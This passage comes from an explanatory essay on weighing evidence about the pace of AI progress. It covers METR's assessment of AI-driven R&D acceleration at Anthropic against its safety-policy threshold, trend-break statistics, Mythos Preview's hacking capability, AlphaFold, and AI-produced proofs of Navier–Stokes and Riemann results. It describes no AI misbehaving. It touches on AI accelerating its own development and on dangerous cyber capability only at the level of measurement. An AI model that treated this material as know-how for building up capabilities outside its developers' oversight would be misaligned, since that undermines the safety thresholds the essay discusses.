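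That is decent evidence against a single straight line, but neither of the trends compared allowed for a sudden jump in scores. The first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the supposed break and just after its 90% interval ends in August. A jump could explain the early date. If scores jump by J points and the slope rises by d points a year, the new line extended backwards meets the old one J/d years before the jump. If the slope rises by 7.1 points a year, a jump of about three points in September would make the lines meet in April. Epoch AI's 2026 study found a jump when it fitted a trend that allowed for one.

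Epoch AI's earlier analysis also found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The best models at that point had horizons of roughly 20 to 40 minutes. They had just passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder. Some of the speed-up may therefore come from using task length as the scale.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

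Reasoning models arrived in 2024, so they don't tell us whether progress has sped up again since. The best evidence on that comes from inside Anthropic. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, and published the results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

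METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR compared the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
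| The same, under other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

A 1.9-fold speed-up means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The 95% interval accounts for noise in the data but not for the possibility that METR chose the wrong analysis. The range across analyses is more worrying, since 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low relative to other companies' scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

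METR guesses AI's own work accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

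Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, but the public has to trust METR's judgment about what they contain. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

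In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) offers a way to check whether the estimate is plausible. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She notes that models improve through more training compute and better methods. If better methods supplied half of past progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress while compute kept growing at its old rate. If they supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for some uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

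Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra labour alone has a limited effect. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about 12-fold. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both numbers are very rough, and people may be poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

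The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the doubling threshold. The public benchmark data can't show whether the speed-up has reached 2, because the plausible range is 1.3 to 3.

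### Competing explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

Part of the 1.9 may come from a one-time jump. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the line through its earlier leading models. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but was only about one point above that line. If better research methods had lifted all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 should have scored higher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of larger models. If Mythos's size explains the gain, progress might slow again afterwards.

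Anthropic's unreleased models make a one-time jump, with no lasting speed-up, a less likely explanation for the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate afterwards. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they keep improving too fast. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

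In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart to allow for both a jump and a change of slope. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well. The ratio becomes 1.69 if the slope changes ten weeks after Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it. These ratios use all the models before Mythos as their baseline, while METR's baseline ends in October 2025, so subtracting 1.63 from METR's 1.9 doesn't give the size of the jump. But the replot shows that a real change of slope can remain after allowing for a jump.

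dprkay's own guess is that the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. dprkay also admits that the whole pattern could be noise, since the error bars are large. METR's finding about compute is awkward for the theory of a jump due to model size. If training compute didn't grow faster than before, a bigger model can't easily explain why Mythos was so far above the line. dprkay suggests that Mythos might have been on the usual compute trend while the later Opus models were below it.

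Even a real change in slope might have little to do with AI doing research. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the blogger points out that the 2024 speed-up was largely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such break that year but had one of about the same size in late 2025, visible even in the public ECI. Each company sped up about twofold once, so the overall frontier isn't moving at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

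This would also help explain why METR found only a 1.4-fold speed-up with all developers included, because the earlier period would already contain OpenAI's faster progress. It fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025, but conflicts with its view that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. The evidence that might settle this disagreement is in the redacted part of the report, but future models should also help. If Anthropic has only caught up with a change that OpenAI made earlier, its progress should continue at roughly the new rate. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the rate should keep rising, and OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time, since its researchers also use AI heavily.

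## Placing one result against the trend

When a new model sets a record, AI may have leapt ahead, or the score may be about what the earlier trend led people to expect. To find out which, extend the earlier trend to the model's release date and convert the gap into time:

months ahead of trend = (observed score − predicted score) / monthly rate

Suppose an index rises by 1.25 points a month, and a model scores 157 when the trend predicts 152. The model is 5 points above the trend, which puts it four months ahead (5/1.25 = 4).

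Whether a four-month lead is unusual depends on how far models normally fall from the trend line. If the standard deviation around the line is 2 points, the new model is 2.5 standard deviations above the prediction. On a bell curve, about one model in 160 would score that high by chance. But people often look at a model because it scored high, and if they follow 20 models, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 12%. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the model would still be four months ahead, but about one model in six would do at least as well by chance.

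The monthly rate matters just as much. On an index that rises by only 0.25 points a month, the same 5-point gap equals 20 months of progress. A result can look far ahead just because the field had been moving slowly. If the field had not been moving at all, the formula would divide by zero.

The trend has to come from earlier models only, because including the new score would pull the line up. The line's prediction is also uncertain. If the prediction of 152 has a standard error of 1.5 points, the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points, and the model is only 2 standard deviations above the trend.

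### Jumps in older technologies

The idea of measuring a leap in units of time goes back to a study of older technologies by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), Katja Grace and three colleagues tried to find out how often technologies jump ahead, as a guide to whether AI might.

In the group's example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the measure would have taken 100 years to reach 800, so the invention came 95 years early. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it. This judgment is a rougher way of allowing for scatter.

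The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Only 14 were both large and robust, and just ten events caused them. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained one. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. These are five of the ten events:

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
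| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | About 400 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

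The size of a jump can depend almost entirely on the curve used for the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the growth of the Royal Navy's largest ships was closer to a hyperbola, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Similarly, if progress on an AI index is already accelerating and the analyst extends a straight line, an ordinary new model will look ahead of trend.

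The choice of measure can create a jump too. The telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was faster than a ship only for messages of up to about 1,400 words. Grace writes that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919 but lacked the range to cross the ocean, so none of that progress showed in the record for crossing it. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, years of progress in speed appeared in the record at once. A benchmark that gives no credit for partial solutions could similarly hide progress until models can complete whole solutions.

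AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the old rate of progress to predict what comes next after one jump, and switches to a faster trend after two jumps in a row. It also measures each jump from the last data point, so a model that only matches a record-breaking predecessor doesn't count as a second jump. If jumps were measured from a fitted line instead, both models would be ahead of it.

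The study found no jump of more than ten years in image recognition with AlexNet, the neural network that won a major contest in 2012, or in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points to a 2007 jump in chess, but of only a bit over five years. These thresholds are much too coarse for current AI, so this section uses months. On an index that rises by 1.25 points a month, ten years of progress is 150 points, more than seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI.

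### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it considered the model dangerously good at hacking. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) addressed this dispute by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, built much like the ECI, and comparing each model with the linear trend since early 2025.

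Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is quite uncertain, but even the low end of its interval is three months.

The sceptics had reason to doubt Mythos Preview's lead. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The lead became clear once testers had the April version and newer, harder benchmarks.

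Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw in software. Finding new flaws is a different skill, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code, so it had no trend to compare Mythos Preview with. Instead, it looked at published counts of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations, which were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. On curl, heavily checked software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

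A model's lead over the trend also shrinks by one month every month unless a newer model extends it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, two months after Mythos Preview, and it was only modestly better at these tasks. A model as good as Mythos Preview would still have been about five months ahead in June. This looks more like a single jump than a faster rate of improvement, although two models from one company are too few to be sure.

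The number of months ahead also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that society's response should depend on the model's absolute ability and on the trend, not on its lead over other models. He is right, since a model exactly on trend can still be the first able to break into important systems.

### AlphaFold at the CASP contests

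Unlike most sciences, protein structure prediction has a blind contest, CASP, with results going back to 1994. Every two years, the organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or are about to, but have not published. Entrants predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that a prediction gets right. A random prediction scores 20 to 30, one with the right overall shape scores more than about 50, and one with the fine details right scores about 90.

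*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives the best median scores in the hardest category, proteins with no recognisable similarity to any known structure.

| Contest | Best median score, hardest category | Gain since the previous contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 40 | |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | 58.9 | About 19 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 | About 28 |

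In his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who also competed that year, calculated that AlphaFold's advance was "roughly two CASPs in one (really ~1.8x)", meaning 1.8 times the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016. Contests are 24 months apart, so AlphaFold was about 19 months ahead of trend (0.8 × 24). The second-best group improved by almost exactly one contest's worth, so the rest of the field was on trend.

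AlQuraishi tells readers to take his figure with "a mountainful of salt", because the trend rests on only three contests. Scores had barely improved for about ten years before 2012. If the average included those years, with zero gain in each of their five contests, it would be two sevenths as large. The 2018 result would then represent 6.3 contests' progress and be more than ten years ahead of trend, enough for AI Impacts to call it a moderate jump. The shorter baseline is probably better, because new methods had ended the stagnation.

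The gain could also have come from easier proteins, but Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, found that the hardest category had been about equally difficult in the last three contests. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) write that other groups had passed AlphaFold's 2018 level by the 2020 contest, which is roughly when a 19-month lead would suggest they'd catch up.

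AlQuraishi suspected that the 2018 gain might be a one-off, since "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". He noted that if the new pace continued, the average score in the hardest category would reach about 85 in 2022. AlphaFold 2 passed that level in 2020. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he recalls that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, yet AlphaFold 2's median across all categories was 92.4. He had assumed that the last points would be much harder to gain than the earlier ones, so the fine detail came most of a decade before he expected, a far larger lead than the two years measured against a straight line.

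### The 2025 Olympiad gold medals

Experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems at the 2025 Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence of progress because of which problems came up that year.

Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 means "brutal". He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes formal proofs, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. A model that could solve everything rated up to 26 would therefore have received the same score in 2025 as one that could solve everything up to 49.

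The solutions showed little that was new. The hardest problem the models solved can be solved with the obvious approach of substituting prime numbers into the given condition. On the easiest problem, the models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence.

Epoch AI does grant that the models were more reliable, because each had only one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the five proofs. It also says the medals should have changed the minds of people who didn't know what earlier models could do. That may explain why so many mathematicians were shocked by a result that specialists in AI evaluation found unremarkable.

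### How far a result should change your mind

Suppose you are undecided between a view on which AI is improving fast and a view on which it is improving slowly. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new result:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result on the fast view / probability on the slow view)

The table starts from even odds, so the fast view has a 50% chance of being right.

| Probability on the fast view | Probability on the slow view | Fast view's chance if the result happens | Fast view's chance if it doesn't |
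|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

In the top row, the ratio is 3, so even odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. In the bottom row, it is 1.125, because the result was likely under both views. How famous a result is doesn't change this calculation. If Epoch AI is right about the Olympiad, the gold medals were similar to the bottom row, and a failure on the easy problems would have been more informative than the success.

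People who start with different probabilities should still have different ones after seeing the same result. Someone who gave the fast view a 10% chance would move to 25% after the result in the top row, and could reasonably remain a sceptic.

The rule also works with scores. Suppose, for the earlier model that scored 157, that the slow view predicted 152 and the fast view 155, each with a bell-curve scatter of 2 points. A score of 157 is then about 14 times as likely on the fast view, which raises the chance that the fast view is right from 50% to 93%. If the scatter is 4 points, the ratio is only about 2 and the chance rises to just 66%. An analyst who underestimates the scatter will therefore be much too confident.

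Writing down probabilities in advance helps, but the forecasts need careful wording. Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 Olympiad gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution. Models then solved problem 3. Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest, but that year's problem 3 was rated only 25 for difficulty, so the result warranted a smaller change of mind than the literal forecast implied. A forecast about problems rated 40 or more would have matched the intended question better.

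Related results should not each count in full. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would move even odds to 9 to 1. If the same new model produced both, the second was likely once the first had happened, so the combined ratio is closer to 3.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 6% chance of success if AI is improving quickly and a 2% chance if it is improving slowly. A company announces that its system has solved the problem but doesn't report its failed attempts.

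| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success, fast view | Chance of at least one success, slow view | Fast view's chance after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 75% |
| 10 | 46% | 18% | 72% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 87% | 53% |

With 100 attempts, a success was likely under both views, so the announcement is almost worthless as evidence of pace. The problem is the unreported failures, not the number of attempts. If the company had reported that exactly six of the 100 attempts succeeded, the ratio would be about 14.5, and the fast view's chance would rise to 94%.

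Selecting the best of many results can also create a false lead. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a company tests 100 versions of a model that are all equally good and exactly on trend, and the test has a random error of 2 points, the best version will score about 5 points too high and appear to be four months ahead of trend. A second test on new questions would remove most of that lead.

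When a system selects among its own answers without being shown the right one, the selection is part of its ability. MathArena, which tests models on recent competition problems, had each model write 32 solutions to an Olympiad problem and choose among them in a knockout tournament, without seeing the right answer. The only extra question is how much the additional computing cost.

Companies can also skew the record by not publishing weak results. Before the Olympiad, Epoch AI noted that Google might publish AlphaProof's results only if they were impressive, and it did not know how to correct for this. CASP largely avoids the problem because entrants submit their predictions before the answers are public, and the organisers publish every prediction.

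### A checklist for a single result

1. How many attempts did the system make, on how many problems, and who chose which to report? If nobody will say, treat the result as the best of many.
2. How much computing did it use, and what would an older model do with the same budget? The $15 million or more that Aaronson estimates for Navier–Stokes and the roughly $1,000 for von Hippel's nine-loop calculation are evidence about very different things.
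3. What did people contribute? They may have chosen the problem, given hints, corrected mistakes or picked out the useful parts of failed answers. CASP makes some of this visible by giving automatic servers 72 hours and other entrants three weeks, which leaves time for human input.
4. Was the result new, and was it harder than what AI had already done? A system may also know a specialised method that makes a problem easier. On one problem in the 2025 US contest, models recognised a link to an obscure topic called Gabriel graphs, although it wasn't enough to solve the problem.
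5. Who checked the answer, and how reliable was the check? For one protein in the 2020 CASP contest, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw measurements better than the laboratory's own structure did, so a low score there was partly the answer key's fault.

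## A worked case: the Navier–Stokes solution and the results that followed

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026, it said how long the run took, how many agents it used and what its staff did. That is more than companies usually disclose, and enough to work through most of the checklist.

### The question and the answer

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids. They treat a fluid as continuous, with no molecules, and they include viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly and tends to smooth out motion. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, or blow-up.

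The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the Millennium problems, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, the fluid's motion always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. Under C and D, the motion can break down in those two spaces, and a smooth outside force may push the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed becomes unbounded at a finite time while its total energy stays bounded.

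Any flow satisfies the equations with some force, because whatever is left over when you put the flow into them can be labelled the force. According to OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), the hard part is choosing a flow that blows up while the leftover force stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin column. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height like τ^(1/2−h), and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The energy in the column is proportional to its volume times the speed squared:

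τ^(3/2−h) × τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

When the time left falls by a factor of 100, the column gets 10 times narrower and the fluid moves slightly more than 10 times faster. The energy still falls about ninefold, because the column holds much less fluid.

This flow alone would need an infinite force at the column's edge, where the column meets slower fluid. The proof adds fine ripples there. They grow by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers, and they carry momentum to where it is missing. This cancels the infinite part of the force and leaves a smooth one.

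### How OpenAI found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set the model on all the open ones and a few other problems. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve an easier problem, a blow-up with no outside force in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

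The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, and they switched to a later version of the model during the run. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years.

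Aaronson's estimate of the cost is at least $15 million, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put it at several million in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The two figures may cover different work. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. If $15 million covered all 300 billion, the average cost was $50 per million tokens, and Navier–Stokes alone cost $6.5 million.

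The written proof is 166 pages long. A week after its release, Aaronson thought that probably nobody had yet read and understood it.

### The human approach and the dispute over credit

Most researchers had been looking for singularities with computer simulations. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct them by pure analysis, and he extended it with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They build a flow from infinitely many layers. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that each layer adds small, fine ripples, which the existing flow amplifies exponentially until they dominate and the next layer can begin. By 2023 the pair had proved a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, which the Clay Institute's rules don't allow.

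Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used several companies' AI models to extend this approach to smooth forces. By 22 August they had a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, checked in Lean. They wanted to write it up properly, but OpenAI heard about their progress. They published in a hurry late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he called "AI slop".

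Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to work he and Alpöge had done with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before it was public. It says that nobody looked up specific user data, and that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, though it can't rule this out. It also says that it offered them a joint announcement, and it recognises that they were first to prove the Euler result with a force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that other scientists need to know whether they can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work.

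It is less disputed that both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine reports this, and Aaronson says everyone agrees. Yet OpenAI's paper doesn't mention either of them in its survey of earlier research. The constructions do seem to differ. Both use a large flow to amplify ripples on ever finer scales, but in one of them, as Tao describes it, the ripples barely affect the large flow, while OpenAI's ripples are meant to act back on it.

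Whatever the agents borrowed, they also had to get a smooth force with viscosity present, and nobody had published a way to do that. Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

### The case without an outside force

In mid-September the question was still open for a fluid with no external force acting on it. Alpöge and Buckmaster settled it on 20 November, with heavy use of AI, by proving that such a fluid can also blow up. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that experts had expected their method to work. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

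The proof comes with a Lean formalization. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported a day later that the pair had not yet released the key numerical calculation, and that many mathematicians regard the unforced version as the real problem. The unforced result is also stronger, because zero force counts as a smooth force.

### Its value as mathematics and as evidence

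The September proof answered a famous question but has so far explained little. Two weeks after the announcement, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that mathematicians were not learning much from it. The proof has no immediate practical use either, since real fluids are made of molecules. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was thrilled to see it solved but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. After ten weeks, the unforced proof had superseded the theorem.

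The result is stronger as evidence of ability. The proof was new, a computer checked it, and Quanta Magazine considered it by far the most important that AI had produced. People chose the problem, divided it up and moved ideas between groups, but OpenAI doesn't describe them supplying any of the mathematics. The rumour may have helped by giving OpenAI a reason to spend so much.

The result is much weaker evidence about pace. OpenAI tried six Millennium problems and solved one, but it took agents away from the other five, so one in six isn't a fair success rate. It gave no figures for an older model with the same budget. There was also no earlier trend in solving Millennium problems, so nobody can calculate how many months ahead of trend the solution was.

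### October: hundreds of results and half of another Millennium problem

OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October, came from an internal model that appears to be the one that produced the Navier–Stokes solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of the problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27% (about 100). Its total of more than 300 therefore seems to include partial solutions.

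The model tried about 4,000 problems, made progress on 372 (9%) and fully solved 6%. Lean proofs cover 42% of the 372. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics.

People chose the problems but did little to guide the work on most of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000. Including failed attempts, and assuming they cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. That is at least several hundred times cheaper than the Navier–Stokes solution.

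Some of these results are major. One is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results in the same release, so an error in either would break it.

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on. The result solves half of a Millennium problem. Kagan-Kans reported that the other half, called the mass gap, was still open in late November.

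### The Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the size of its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zeros lie in part of the region where they might have been, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the first limit is about 100 trillion and the second about 100 million.

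Alpöge announced his proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes result. He had worked with an internal version of Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several Lean checkers the next day.

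So far the proof exists only as computer code. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). As with Navier–Stokes, mathematicians got the answer well before they got an explanation. Tao expects them to take some time to digest it, but says they can at least ask a human author for help.

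People may have been close to their own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it. If the draft is correct, AI did not prove the hypothesis years before people could have.

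The next landmark was a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that Anthropic posted on 2 December. It concerns operators, which are rules that send each point of a space to a point in the same space and respect addition and scaling. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point alone and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator with no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

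### What the series adds to the first result

The results that followed Navier–Stokes came from two companies' models and several areas of mathematics, and many needed only a small budget and a single prompt. They greatly weaken the explanation a sceptic could have given after Navier–Stokes alone, that one company had spent millions of dollars on one problem for which two mathematicians had already found an approach.

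The Riemann proof should have surprised even people who had taken Navier–Stokes into account. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

The series is still a poor measure of the rate of improvement. If the same model produced the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results, they show what that model can do but not how fast models are improving. Costs don't show a trend either. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems in August for about $2,000 in tokens. That is about $200 each, within the range that Leech and colleagues estimate for October, though the October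 problems may have been harder.

### Bunched results

Several landmarks in one month can look like acceleration even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. If landmarks arrive independently at an average of m a month, the chance of exactly k in a given month follows the Poisson formula:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

If results average one a month, a given month has a 37% chance of none, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. But the chance that at least one month in a year has three or more is 63%.

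The table compares this with a rate of two a month. The last column is calculated using Bayes' rule, starting from even odds between the two rates.

| Observation | Chance at one a month | Chance at two a month | Chance that the rate is two, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more in a month chosen in advance | 8% | 32% | 80% |
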